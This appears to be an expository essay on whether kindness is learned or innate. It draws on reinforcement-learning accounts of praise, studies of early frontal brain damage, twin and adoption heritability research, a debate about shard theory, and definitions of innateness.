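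In these experiments, people learned what their network liked by looking at its tweets, before they received any likes of their own. In the first experiment, the odds were about 5 to 1 that participants who had seen mostly outrage would post an outraged tweet first. Those who had seen only neutral tweets were more likely to start with a neutral one. People who had seen mostly outrage then changed their behavior less in response to likes, perhaps because they already knew what would be popular, though they also had less room to increase their outrage.

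Praise can also convey information about what someone wants. A father might say "well done" each time his daughter puts a toy back in its box. If his praise is just a reward worth 1 point, putting away ten toys earns her 10, and she can earn another 10 by tipping them out and starting again. To prevent this, he would have to take away at least 10 points each time she tips out the box. Some children do make a game of it, but a child who understands that he wants a tidy room has no reason to. She treats his praise as information about the goal, and can keep the room tidy when he isn't there to praise her.

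Likes on social media could also inform users about what their followers think. A user who gets many likes for an angry tweet may enjoy them, or may conclude that her followers consider the matter serious. Either response would lead her to post more outrage, so the Twitter data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

If children treat praise and blame as evidence, they could infer moral rules much as they work out what a word means. Suppose a girl hears adults object to hitting, pushing, biting and pinching. The rule might be "don't hurt people" or the broader "don't annoy people". Suppose also that the narrow rule forbids 10 kinds of behavior, that the broad one forbids those and 10 more, and that adults are equally likely to mention anything their rule forbids. Each example is then twice as probable under the narrow rule (1/10 against 1/20), so four examples favor it by 2⁴, or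 16 to 1. If she first thought the two rules equally likely, she should now be about 94 percent confident that the narrow one is right.

A child who only ever hears adults object to things people do might infer a rule against doing harm but no rule against letting it happen. She would later object to pushing the man off the footbridge because it breaks the rule, even if the thought of pushing had never become unpleasant. This explanation is a serious alternative to the model-free account.

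Knowing a rule doesn't make a person want to follow it. Cushman suggests that the motivation may come from the model-free system, which may attach value to mental actions, such as recalling a rule, as well as physical ones. A man who breaks a promise because the benefits seem to outweigh the drawbacks, and then loses a friend over it, might learn to trust the rule next time. If breaking promises keeps working out well, he might learn to weigh benefits and drawbacks instead.

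### Where does the reward come from?

These models can explain how the boy at nursery learns not to push, provided that the result is bad for him in some way. Crockett mentions punishment and the other child's distress. Punishment could teach even a completely selfish boy, but the other child's distress can teach a boy only if he already finds it unpleasant.

Cushman draws on a theory of psychopathy from Blair and colleagues that treats crying and fearful expressions as unconditioned punishments, which work without prior learning. Most children therefore learn to dislike actions that cause distress. Psychopaths react less to distress and also learn poorly from punishment in general. The theory combines ordinary learning with an inborn social response, which is close to Byrnes's position. However, a child may dislike only the noise, like a newborn who cries when it hears crying.

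Model-based learning also doesn't explain the values that kindness depends on. A person can predict that the man on the footbridge will die and still not care. Cushman says that a model-based system "could be apathetic about others' lives", and he assumes that it assigns value to lives when he explains why it would favor saving five people.

Experience can change how strongly people respond to others' pain. In *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, people who watched others respond with high or low empathy changed their own empathy ratings to match. Activity also changed in the anterior insula, a brain region involved in empathy, which makes it less likely that they were only copying the ratings. But the participants already responded to others' pain before the experiment, so the study doesn't show where that response came from.

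Byrnes thinks that people are born with a drive to feel liked. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* proposes instead that children learn to value approval through secondary reinforcement, and eventually value it for its own sake. Babies might learn to value a caregiver's happiness in much the same way, because it tends to bring food and cuddles. This learning could start in the womb, since a mother's moods affect her body chemistry during pregnancy.

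The proposal explains how people could learn to want approval, but it offers no experimental evidence that they do. The paper also argues that approval and disapproval are a safer way to learn, since a scolding teaches a child to avoid a poisonous mushroom with much less harm than eating one, and that a good reputation was valuable to early humans. Both are reasons why evolution might have made approval rewarding from birth, and the paper accepts that its wider theory is compatible with that.

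A learned liking for approval should fade if approval stops bringing other rewards, but this is hard to test because people who approve of us usually remain useful to us. Likes from strangers online are a better test, since they rarely lead to other rewards.

Brady and colleagues found that the longer people had been using Twitter, the less recent feedback affected how much outrage they expressed. They suggest that experienced users have already learned what gets likes, but these users may also find likes less rewarding than they once did. Researchers could test this by changing what earns likes. Experienced users should then change what they post only if they still find likes rewarding.

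## What does frontal brain damage in infancy show about how morality is acquired?

Children who suffer damage to the front of the brain in their first years often grow up to lie, steal and hurt people, and some of them reason about right and wrong like much younger children. Adults with similar damage also develop serious problems, but they can usually still explain what a person ought to do. The contrast suggests that people acquire much of their moral knowledge during childhood and need this part of the brain to acquire it. It is much weaker evidence about whether the rewards through which people learn morality are inborn.

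Most of the research concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes, above the eyes. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) reviewed studies of people with damage there and found problems with making decisions, imagining the future, reacting physically to emotional sights, recognizing emotions, empathy and moral judgment. The neurologist Antonio Damasio thinks the area links situations to the feelings that accompanied similar situations in the past, so that someone who once lost money on a rash deal feels uneasy when offered another.

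A card game called the Iowa Gambling Task shows what happens without this link. Two of its four decks pay $100 a card but take back $1,250 over every ten cards, for a net loss of $250. The other two pay only $50 a card but take back $250 over every ten, for a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually move to the low-paying decks, and their skin starts to sweat slightly before they choose from a losing one. People with ventromedial damage play poorly and have abnormal skin responses, but Greene and Haidt (2002) point out that they do surprisingly well on IQ tests.

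### Adults who still know the rules

One patient, known as EVR, was a successful professional with a happy marriage until he developed a tumor in this area. After surgery he divorced twice and lost his money in business ventures that were bound to fail.

Such patients can know how people should behave. Saver and Damasio (1991), in *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient with acquired sociopathy*, studied someone whose damage dated from the age of 35. The tests included standard moral dilemmas, such as the story of Heinz, a poor man whose wife will die unless he steals an expensive drug. Psychologists score the reasons people give, rather than whether they approve of the theft, on three levels from the work of Lawrence Kohlberg. People at the lowest level think about punishment and their own interests, those at the middle level about what others expect, and those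 at the highest about general principles. This patient scored on the border between the middle and highest levels, according to a review of 27 studies by Lloyd, Montoya and colleagues (2021), *Unravelling moral cognition in acquired brain injury*.

Adult patients do answer some moral questions unusually. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six people with damage on both sides of the brain. They were more willing than others to approve of directly harming one person to save several, mainly in dilemmas that healthy people also find hard. Either greater concern for the people saved or a weaker dislike of doing harm could produce these answers. In the invented footbridge example, removing the learned dislike of pushing raises the probability of approval from 27 to 73 percent, with no added concern for the five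 workers. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* describes other studies in which these patients had weaker skin responses when they faced such choices. That finding fits a weaker dislike of harm better than greater concern.

The patients also pay less attention to what people intend. In *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent* (Young, Bechara and colleagues, 2010), nine adult patients judged failed attempts to harm someone more leniently than other people did. A failed murder attempt leaves nobody hurt, so a person who judges mostly by results sees little wrong with it.

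### Two children who never seemed to learn them

In 1999 a team in Iowa described two young adults who had suffered frontal brain damage in infancy. A vehicle ran over the first, a girl, when she was 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, but by the age of three she hardly responded to punishment. At 14 she was so disruptive that she had to enter the first of several treatment facilities. She stole from her family and from other children, lied constantly, abused people and had no friends. She became pregnant at 18 and was later dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs. She never expressed guilt.

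The second was a boy who had surgery for a tumor in the right frontal lobe at three months. He had only mild difficulties in his first school years. By nine he had little motivation and occasionally exploded with anger. His behavior got much worse after high school, when he ran up large debts, stole, threatened people and sometimes attacked them. He fathered a child and did not look after it.

Both patients grew up in stable homes with college-educated parents who gave them a lot of time, and their siblings behaved normally. Unlike the neglected children in Bucharest, some of whom had callous traits, these two received plenty of good care but seemed unable to learn from it.

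Their intelligence and memory were normal. But when the researchers gave them moral dilemmas, they reasoned mostly about how to avoid punishment, as children of about ten do. They also thought of few ways to settle ordinary disputes, such as two people wanting to watch different television channels. In the gambling task they kept choosing the bad decks, and their skin didn't respond before they chose. It responded normally to a sudden loud noise, so their bodies could still react to something unpleasant when it happened.

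The team compared the patients with psychopaths but noticed differences. The patients' aggression seemed impulsive rather than planned, and they broke rules so openly, and covered it up so badly, that they resembled small children.

Two earlier cases fit this pattern less neatly. *The Comportmental Learning Disabilities of Early Frontal Lobe Damage* (Price, Daffner and colleagues, 1990) described a man with damage from his first week of life and a woman who was hit by a car at age four. Over ten years, the man had gone to prison eight times and to psychiatric hospitals 27 times. Yet he thought that Heinz should steal the drug because "human life is more important than money", which is a middle-level answer. When he made a vulnerable woman pregnant, his main worry was whether her father would kill him. The woman in the study, who was injured later in childhood than the man, gave a lowest-level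 answer, that Heinz would end up in jail and then in the electric chair.

The man therefore had the same gap between knowing and acting as many adult patients, although his injury was the earliest of the four. In their discussion, Lloyd and colleagues place him at the lowest level with the other three, which makes the effect of age look more consistent than it is.

Price and colleagues also found problems unrelated to morality. They showed both patients four plants that differed in food, water and leaf lotion, and asked why two were dying. Neither patient could work out that only the food mattered. Both also had trouble spotting why a set of directions would confuse a lost driver. Some of their apparent moral immaturity could therefore be difficulty with complicated reasoning of any kind, or with seeing things from somebody else's position.

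### Does earlier injury do more harm?

Comparing these children with adult patients is difficult because researchers usually gave the two groups different tests. Lloyd and colleagues found that studies of age at injury mostly scored the reasons people gave, while studies of the location of the damage mostly scored the choices they made.

Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, avoided this by giving everyone the same scenarios. They compared eight people injured before age 17 with six injured as adults, nine with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* (2014), the University of Iowa's account, describes 50 scenarios, some of which set a selfish action against a moral rule. The early-injured group was more likely than any other to approve of actions such as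 harming an annoying boss. Patients injured before age five approved most often, followed by those injured between 8 and 17. Those injured as adults rejected such actions about as often as healthy people did.

The early-injured patients distinguished between actions. They approved of actions such as lying to save others from physical harm about as often as everyone else. The researchers infer that the patients appreciate other people's welfare but have trouble weighing it against their own interests. That is possible, but approving of an imaginary lie that helps somebody requires no sacrifice, and the patients may simply know that most people would approve.

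Eight people, split between two ranges of age at injury, can't establish a precise relationship between that age and harm. The early-injured patients were also younger when they took the test (17 to 37, versus 43 to 66 for the adult-injured patients), so some of the difference between the groups could reflect how younger and older people answer such questions.

Studies of children provide some evidence that age at injury matters. In one study described by Lloyd and colleagues, nearly all of 16 children with frontal damage reasoned less maturely than healthy children of similar ages. In another, with 15 children, earlier injuries were associated with less mature reasoning, but some of the children had damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain. Results for teenagers are mixed. A group of 25 with mostly mild head injuries reasoned about as well as others their age, but later studies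 found deficits.

Early damage may also be worse for reasons that aren't specific to morality. *Moral reasoning in children with focal brain insults to frontotemporal regions* cites a study of 240 people with localized brain damage in which earlier injuries were associated with lower IQ, though scores stayed in the average range.

### The girl who did well

*Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex in the first years of life* (Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues, 2009) covers all the patients in an Iowa registry who met the study's criteria and whose prefrontal damage occurred by about age five. Six of the seven had severe social problems, compared with none of seven people with childhood damage outside the frontal lobes. A difference that large would occur by chance about 0.5 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test). The psychologist who rated the patients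 knew the purpose of the study, but the parents' separate ratings of impulsiveness and emotional instability largely agreed with the psychologist's.

The researchers also examined each patient's scans without knowing the behavioral results. They used "ventromedial" to mean a fairly small area on the underside of the frontal lobes.

| Age at injury | Sex | Side of frontal damage | Damage in the ventromedial area | Social impairment |
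|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before birth | Male | Both | Partial, right | Severe |
| Birth | Male | Right | None | Severe |
| 7 days | Female | Both | None | Severe |
| 3 months | Male | Right | None | Severe |
| 16 months | Female | Both | Partial, both sides | Severe |
| 56 months | Male | Both | Partial, right | Severe |
| 62 months | Female | Right | Severe, right | None |

Three of the six impaired patients had no recorded damage in the ventromedial area, while the girl who did well had lost at least three-quarters of it on the right, so it is hard to attribute the impairments to that area alone. The area may still have been affected in those three patients, because some researchers draw its boundaries more widely and damage to the nerve fibers beneath can cut off healthy tissue. Still, the results are better evidence that children need working frontal lobes to develop normally than that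 they need any one part of them.

Anderson and colleagues suggest that the right side may matter more for social behavior in males and the left side more in females, which would explain why the girl did not have the problems seen in the two boys with right-sided damage. But she is only one case, and she was also the oldest of the seven when injured. She was only nine at her latest assessment and may still develop these problems. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* notes that they sometimes appear only later, as social demands increase.

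Some of the same people may also appear in all three studies, since the patients injured at 3 and 16 months closely match the pair from 1999, and Taber-Thomas and colleagues recruited from an Iowa registry too. Selection is another problem. Price and colleagues' two patients had come to psychiatrists because of their behavior, and a child who recovered completely would have had no such reason to see one.

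### What this means for inborn morality

The simplest explanation is that children build up moral knowledge with the help of the frontal lobes and can later recall it without them. Patients injured in adulthood still know that it is wrong to hurt others, but several patients injured early in life reasoned as if they had never known it. If people were born with this knowledge and the brain kept it in the damaged area, an injury in adulthood should destroy it. If the brain kept it somewhere else, an early injury shouldn't prevent a child from having it.

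This is a reasonable argument against inborn moral rules, but it has two gaps. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* suggests that distant parts of the brain may need signals from this area to develop normally. If so, an early injury could prevent even inborn knowledge from emerging. The tests also require people to explain their reasoning about dilemmas such as Heinz's in words, which nobody is born able to do. Hamlin's claim of an innate moral core concerns something much simpler, a preference for those who help, and these studies didn't test whether the patients had it.

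The lasting harm from frontal damage in infancy is surprising because young brains often recover well from injury. For example, children who lose the entire left cortex at a similar age seem to have milder language problems than one would expect given how severe the social problems are after early frontal damage. Perhaps no other brain area can take over linking actions to their emotional consequences. But a child who behaves badly also loses friends and schooling, so a moderate difficulty at three could become severe by twenty. People injured as adults had decades of ordinary social life beforehand and can draw on what they learned then.

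None of this favors general learning over Byrnes's inborn social drives. Suppose a child hits a playmate three times and finds the result unpleasant each time, so r is −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of hitting falls from 0 to about −0.88. If brain damage cuts the learning rate to 0.05, the value falls only to about −0.14, and hitting remains almost as attractive as before. The calculation is the same whether r comes from an inborn reaction to the playmate's crying or from a teacher's scolding. Byrnes counts the cortex as part of the Learning Subsystem, so he too would expect damage there to prevent a child from becoming kind, even if every inborn drive were intact.

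The Iowa pair also provide some support for Millidge's view, because they had the broader problems with reward that he expects in people who lack concern for others.

Researchers could look for a surviving social drive by playing early-injured patients a recording of a crying child. If the patients' skin responded to the crying but not when they were about to do something that would cause it, the inborn signal would probably be intact and the learning impaired. If their skin didn't respond to the crying, the result would be harder to interpret, because Byrnes's circuit relies on learned predictors that the damage could also have disrupted. Researchers would also have to play an equally unpleasant noise for comparison, since the Iowa pair reacted normally to one.

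## Do parents make children kind, or do genes?

Affectionate parents seem to make their children slightly kinder, but this effect is hard to separate from that of the genes they pass on. In twin studies, genetic differences account for most of the differences in children's kindness by about age seven, and growing up in one family rather than another accounts for almost none. Genes can also affect what people learn to value, so this doesn't mean that kindness is innate.

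### What parents might do

When a boy at nursery pushes another child, the teacher might tell him off, or she might say, "Look, he's crying because you pushed him." The psychologist Martin Hoffman called the second kind of discipline "induction". It directs the boy's attention to the other child's feelings and to his part in causing them. Hoffman thought that children who often hear such explanations come to feel guilty about hurting people, even when nobody is likely to punish them. A child who only gets shouted at may think more about his own troubles than about the child he pushed.

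Induction works best if the boy already minds that the other child is crying, so it could train an inborn drive like Byrnes's Sympathy Reward by making sure he notices the suffering he caused.

Grazyna Kochanska, another psychologist, distinguishes children who tidy up willingly from those who do it only while their mother keeps reminding them. She thinks willing compliance comes from a warm relationship in which parent and child respond to each other's wishes. She also expects the best approach to depend on the child's temperament. A fearful child feels uneasy after a mild rebuke, so gentle discipline is enough. A fearless child hardly notices one, and harsher discipline may only make him angry, so his parents have to rely more on his wish to please them.

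Children with affectionate mothers grow up to be somewhat more agreeable. *Parenting in childhood predicts personality in early adulthood* (Wertz, Moffitt and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,232 British twins. When the twins were five and ten, each mother talked about each child for five minutes, and trained listeners rated how warm or dissatisfied she sounded. When the twins were 18, interviewers who didn't know the earlier results rated each twin on words such as "considerate", "rude" and "spiteful".

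Twins whose mothers had been one standard deviation more affectionate than average scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on agreeableness. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread.) A link of that size accounts for only about 3 percent of the differences between people. Agreeableness is also an imperfect measure of kindness, since an interviewer who has met someone once knows mainly how pleasant that person is to strangers.

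### Who is influencing whom?

A mother passes half of her genes to each child. If some of the genes that make her affectionate also make her children agreeable, affectionate mothers will tend to have agreeable children even if their affection has no effect.

Children also influence their parents, because it's easier to be affectionate toward a child who is pleasant to live with. Among the British twins, five-year-olds with more behavioral and emotional problems received less affection.

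In 1995, the psychologist Judith Rich Harris challenged the idea that parents shape their children's personalities. She thought children learn how to behave outside the home mainly from other children. A girl whose tears bring sympathy at home may find that they get her teased at school, and learn to behave differently there. If Harris is right, parents could have a large effect on how kind a child is to her brother and almost none on how she treats her classmates.

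### How twin studies work

Researchers can estimate heritability from twins because identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. The simplest method divides the differences in a trait into three parts. A is the genetic part, or heritability. C is the part due to the shared environment, which means anything that makes children raised together more alike. E is everything else, including measurement error. The correlations between twins are then

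identical twins: r = A + C

fraternal twins: r = ½A + C

Suppose kindness scores correlate at 0.6 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins. The difference between the correlations is half of A, so A is 2 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.6. C is the identical-twin correlation minus A, which is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and E is the remaining 0.4. If the fraternal correlation were 0.5, A would be 0.2 and C would be 0.4.

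The method assumes that parents and others don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. If they do, some of the effect of that treatment will look genetic.

In *Prosocial behavior from early to middle childhood*, Knafo and Plomin (2006) applied a more elaborate version of the method to 9,424 pairs of twins. Parents rated the twins' prosocial behavior at ages two, three, four and seven. The last three rows of the table follow from the first two.

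| | Age 2 | Age 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic differences (A) | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Shared environment (C) | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Everything else (E) | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Implied correlation, identical twins | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Implied correlation, fraternal twins | 0.63 | 0.34 |

At age two, even fraternal twins were very similar in kindness. By seven, they were only about as similar as their shared genes would predict. Genes contributed both to what stayed the same in a child over the years and to what changed, while the non-shared environment contributed mainly to change.

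The same parent usually rates both twins, so a mother who thinks all her children are sweet will rate them as more alike than they are. This could inflate the estimate for the shared environment at age two. Teachers' ratings largely agreed with parents' when the twins were seven, but teachers didn't rate them at two.

*The Developmental Origins of a Disposition Toward Empathy* avoids this problem because its researchers watched how 409 pairs of twins reacted when their mother or an examiner pretended to be hurt. Between 14 and 36 months, genetic effects again grew and shared environmental effects shrank. More empathic toddlers also helped more, and this link was due mainly to environmental effects. Experience may therefore do much to turn concern into help.

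Results from elsewhere are broadly similar. Hur and Rushton (2007), in *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour*, analyzed mothers' ratings of 514 pairs of South Korean twins aged two to nine. They attributed 55 percent of the differences to genes and 45 percent to the non-shared environment. The effect of genes seemed to grow with age there too, but the sample was too small to confirm this.

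Heritability also depends on how researchers measure kindness. *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood* reports a heritability of 60 to 69 percent at age seven, based on parents' ratings. It also reports an experiment in which children aged seven to nine could make up for another child's exclusion or loss, and there neither genes nor the shared environment had a significant effect. One possible reason is that a single task measures kindness badly. A child may be generous that day because she is in a good mood, and the method counts such chance effects as part of E. But parents' ratings may also reflect something broader than kindness, such as how easy a child is to live with.

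### What parents do can still count as "everything else"

Parents can matter even when the estimate for shared environment (C) is near zero, because C covers only influences that make siblings more alike. Suppose a father explains to both his daughters why teasing hurts, and one takes the lesson seriously while the other ignores it. His explanation has made the girls less alike, so its effect belongs to E, even though both heard the same words.

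Parents also treat siblings differently, even identical twins. In the British study, the correlation between the amounts of affection that identical twins received was at most 0.53. If the twin who receives more affection becomes kinder as a result, that effect is also part of E.

Twin studies also can't detect the effects of anything that all the parents in a study do. If every parent stops their toddler from biting, this may have a large effect on how the children behave but explain none of the differences between them. One critic of Miller's essay (discussed below) pointed out that the same applies to a culture that all the families share.

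### Separating parenting from genes

Most children get their genes and their upbringing from the same people, but adoption separates the two. The Early Growth and Development Study followed 561 adopted children, half of whom had joined their new families within two days of birth. Their biological mothers answered questions about their own antisocial behavior. When the children were 18 months old, researchers filmed some of the adoptive mothers during a three-minute tidying task and counted how often they praised the child, for example by saying "good job". At 27 months, the adoptive mothers rated the children's callous-unemotional behavior.

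Children whose biological mothers had been seriously antisocial showed more callous-unemotional behavior (a standardized effect of 0.16), even though those mothers hadn't raised them. More praise from adoptive mothers went with less of this behavior (−0.19), even after the researchers controlled for how callous the children had seemed at 18 months. The apparent effect of the biological mother's history was 0.24 for children who received little praise and 0.01 for those who received a lot.

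These effects are modest, and some of the biological mothers' influence may have been prenatal rather than genetic. A mother who praises her child readily may also rate him more favorably. Still, the study is good evidence that an inherited risk of callousness can have different effects in different homes.

Identical twins allow an even closer comparison. If a mother is warmer toward one twin than the other, genes, family income and neighborhood can't explain the difference. When Wertz and colleagues compared about 574 identical pairs, the link between affection and agreeableness fell from 0.18 to 0.13. It was 0.15 after they adjusted for the twins' problems at age five, which makes it less likely that the mothers were only reacting to an easier child.

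But the link fell to 0.07 when the researchers left out the 147 families with evidence of physical or sexual maltreatment. That estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, or from the original 0.13. So affection may matter across the normal range, or most of the effect on agreeableness may come from children who were maltreated.

Waller, Hyde and colleagues (2018), in *Parenting is an Environmental Predictor of Callous-Unemotional Traits and Aggression*, also compared identical twins and concluded that parenting affects callousness through the environment. An earlier comparison of identical twins had found little sign that harsh parenting does so. *Why does perceived parenting in adolescence predict maladaptive personality* (2025) gives another reason for caution, suggesting that some of the same genes may affect both how teenagers see their parents' behavior and how their own personalities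 turn out.

Even identical twins can differ in ways that researchers haven't measured. For example, an illness in infancy could affect both one twin's personality and how her mother treats her. Random assignment would deal with this problem. Wertz and colleagues report that parenting programs have improved some of children's traits, such as conscientiousness, but that the effects often fade and few researchers have followed the children into adulthood. A child can also be conscientious without being especially kind. The trial in Bucharest did measure callousness, but it compared foster families with institutions, so it provides little evidence about the differences between ordinary homes.

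### Miller's argument against shard theory

In *The heritability of human values*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used behavior genetics to criticize shard theory. He took the theory to mean that genes set up a few crude rewards before birth, much the same in everybody, and that experience shapes nearly everything else about our values. If so, the heritability of values should fall as children grow up and gain experience. It more often rises. Miller's examples include prosocial behavior, which becomes more heritable between ages two and seven. He also cited evidence that moral intuitions, political views and even vegetarianism are heritable.

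Quintin Pope replied that shard theory had never required everyone to have the same reward circuits. He guessed that genes account for about half of the differences in people's values. He thinks breeders could domesticate foxes only because foxes differ in their inborn rewards. Rewards also keep operating throughout life. Similarly, an artificial learning agent starts by acting at random, and its behavior depends more on its reward function as training goes on.

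Byrnes similarly argued that someone whose inborn rewards would draw her to authoritarian politics can't adopt it during a sheltered childhood in which she never hears the arguments for it. She will probably come across them as an adult. People with similar inborn rewards therefore tend to end up with similar values, but only after they have had time to encounter those values. Byrnes added that the rewards change as the body matures, most obviously at puberty.

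The simple learning rule shows how both trends in the twin data could arise. In one hypothetical pair, both girls find helping equally rewarding (r = 1), but one has learned at home to value it at 0.4 while the other starts at 0. In a second pair, both girls start at 0 but their inborn rewards differ, with r at 1 for one girl and 0.6 for the other. With a learning rate of 0.1, the gap in value within each pair changes as follows.

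| Times each girl has helped | Gap from different homes | Gap from different inborn rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

The effect of the home fades because both girls in the first pair now receive the same reward for helping. If one girl's parents kept rewarding her more, the gap between the girls would last. That might be one reason the shared environment matters more at two, when parents provide most of a child's rewards, than at seven, when friends and teachers reward her too.

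Genes could also affect how people learn rather than what they find rewarding. Turner gave the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable although evolution probably didn't build a circuit for mathematics. Genes might affect how readily the relevant parts of the cortex learn, or how their neurons first connect. This also helps answer another of Miller's objections, that genes influence the structure of the whole cortex. Pope thinks genes can influence the cortex's initial wiring while nearly all of its content still comes from learning.

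These replies seem to me to answer Miller's argument from heritability, but they also mean the twin data don't provide any support for shard theory. Pope said shard theory doesn't strongly predict any particular level of heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. Miller also had a broader complaint, which heritability doesn't settle. He thinks researchers should start by asking which problems a trait evolved to solve, and shard theory explains little about why evolution would have made some social experiences rewarding and not others.

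One reader told Miller that heritability couldn't support his claims. Miller asked which measure of genetic influence would be better, and the reader didn't have one to suggest. The reader agreed with Miller that human values are largely genetic, and objected only to his evidence.

### Why heritability can't identify an inborn drive

Vegetarianism is heritable, even though nobody is born with the concept of a vegetarian. Some people may inherit a stronger reaction to animals' suffering, and others a dislike of the taste of meat. Either can lead to the same learned value. Conversely, the number of legs a person has is not very heritable, even though genes build two legs in nearly everyone, because most people with fewer than two lost one through injury or illness.

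Heritability also changes when the environment does. Suppose genetic differences contribute 3 units to the variance in children's kindness, and differences in their surroundings contribute another 3. Heritability is then 3/6, or 50 percent. If every child starts going to the same excellent nursery, the contribution of their surroundings might fall to 1. Heritability would then rise to 3/4, or 75 percent, even though nobody's genes have changed and the nursery may have made all the children kinder.

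Fuentes and Bird (2022), in *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure*, argue that heritability doesn't measure the relative contributions of nature and nurture, and that human culture makes it especially unsuitable for studying human behavior. I wouldn't go quite that far. Substantial heritability is a good reason not to assume that differences between kind and unkind children come from parenting, though it doesn't show what the genes do.

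If identical twins are unusually similar in kindness, both may have inherited a strong version of Byrnes's compassion circuit. They may instead get a lot of pleasure from smiles, as shard theory would allow, or learn quickly from being told off. They might even have a face that makes other people friendly to them, and have learned to be kind in return. Each of these could produce correlations of 0.6 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins.

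Studies that measure the steps between genes and behavior are more useful than ratings alone. Careful ratings can show that callous-unemotional traits are very heritable, but they can't show how genes lead to those traits, because a child could reach a high score in several ways. *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (Takahashi, Pease and colleagues, 2020) estimated heritability at 76.5 percent for the children's initial level and 43.6 percent for how the traits developed up to age 16.

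*Heritable temperament pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviour* (2016) traces two such pathways in adopted children. Fearless biological mothers tended to have fearless children, who then showed more callous-unemotional behavior. Positive parenting by the adoptive mother weakened this pathway, much as Kochanska would expect. Fearlessness isn't specifically social, and it could make a child callous by making punishment less effective. Biological mothers who showed little interest in closeness to others also had children who were more callous, which looks more like the inheritance of a weak social drive. But the researchers couldn't trace this effect through the children's own interest in closeness, so it remains unclear what those children had inherited.

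## Is "innate or learned" the right question?

Whether kindness as a whole is innate or learned isn't the right question, because "innate" has several meanings. It can mean that a trait is typical of a species, hard to change, unlearned, or useful enough for natural selection to favor it, and a trait can have some of these properties without the others. A better question is what people find rewarding before they have learned to, though reward circuits also develop, and experience affects them.

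### The duckling in the egg

In the 1930s Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the scientific study of animal behavior, divided behavior into instinctive and acquired units. He thought evolution explained the instinctive ones and experience explained the rest. In 1953 the psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected that every behavior has to develop, whatever its evolutionary history, and that experience often contributes in ways that are easy to miss.

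Mameli and Bateson (2006), in *Innateness and the sciences*, describe how Lorenz responded. He conceded that every trait needs an environment, but he still thought one could ask where the information in a behavior comes from. Male sticklebacks, for example, attack objects that are red underneath, as rival males are. Lorenz argued that they do this even if they have never met another male. Food, water and oxygen can't have told them what a rival looks like, so he concluded that the information must be innate. (Later researchers failed to replicate the famous experiment behind this example.)

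Gilbert Gottlieb's work on mallard ducklings shows what this argument can miss. Newly hatched ducklings recognize the call of adult mallards without trial and error, which looks like instinct. But ducklings also call while still in the egg, and hearing their own calls helps them recognize the adult call later. This experience does more than keep them alive, but it doesn't simply give them the adult call to memorize, because the two calls differ in many ways. Mameli and Bateson say in one place that hearing these early calls helps recognition and in another that recognition depends on hearing them, so it is unclear how well ducklings would recognize the adult call without hearing them.

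Hatching the egg in isolation would not have removed this experience, because the duckling provides it for itself. Newborn babies pose the same problem, since they hear themselves cry even in a quiet room. Isolation can show only that an animal doesn't need the experience it has missed. The mice whose cells responded to fights had never seen one before, so they didn't need that experience, but they may still have needed other experience of mice.

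### Twenty-six definitions

Mameli and Bateson examined 26 ways to define "innate" and found problems with all of them. The table gives some examples.

| A trait is innate if... | Problem |
|---|---|
| it needs nothing but genes | No trait qualifies, because genes do nothing by themselves |
| genes influence it | Every trait qualifies |
| it is present at birth | Animals can learn before birth, and much sexual and parental behavior appears only in adults |
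| it is typical of the species | In many bird species, all normal members learn their song from others |
| natural selection favored it by acting on genetic differences | Ospreys need long practice to catch fish, but selection may have favored genes that help them learn |
| evolved mechanisms keep it stable once it has developed | Many young birds learn who their parents are, and later experience hardly changes this |

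Some of these definitions pick out properties that matter to biologists. Mameli and Bateson mainly object that researchers assume these properties go together but have hardly checked this. Hamlin's innate moral core, for example, is supposed to be universal, unlearned and lasting, and each of these claims needs its own evidence. Even if five-day-olds prefer scenes of helping, this wouldn't show that the preference is hard to change later.

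The philosopher Paul Griffiths argued in 2002 that the word "innate" combines three ideas. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, summarizes them as fixity (the trait develops in a wide range of environments), typicality (all members of the species have it) and design (evolution produced it for a purpose). Griffiths thinks people combine them because they tend to believe that each species has an inner essence that makes its members what they are. Biologists reject this belief, but it can still lead people to infer one property from another. Griffiths would drop the word "innate" and have scientists say which property they mean.

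Suppose Byrnes is right that everyone has a circuit that can make an enemy's suffering pleasant. The circuit would be typical of humans, and evolution may well have favored it. But a child who never saw anybody as an enemy might never enjoy another person's pain. Even an unlearned reaction can change. Carruthers points out that people naturally dislike bitter tastes but can learn to enjoy them.

### When percentages mislead

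Even if we compromise and say that kindness is partly innate and partly learned, sometimes we can't give a sensible percentage for each. Imagine two groups of children with different genotypes. Half of each group goes to one nursery and half to another. Their kindness scores are as follows.

| | Quiet nursery | Busy nursery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Genotype B | 2 | 10 | 6 |
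| Average | 6 | 6 | 6 |

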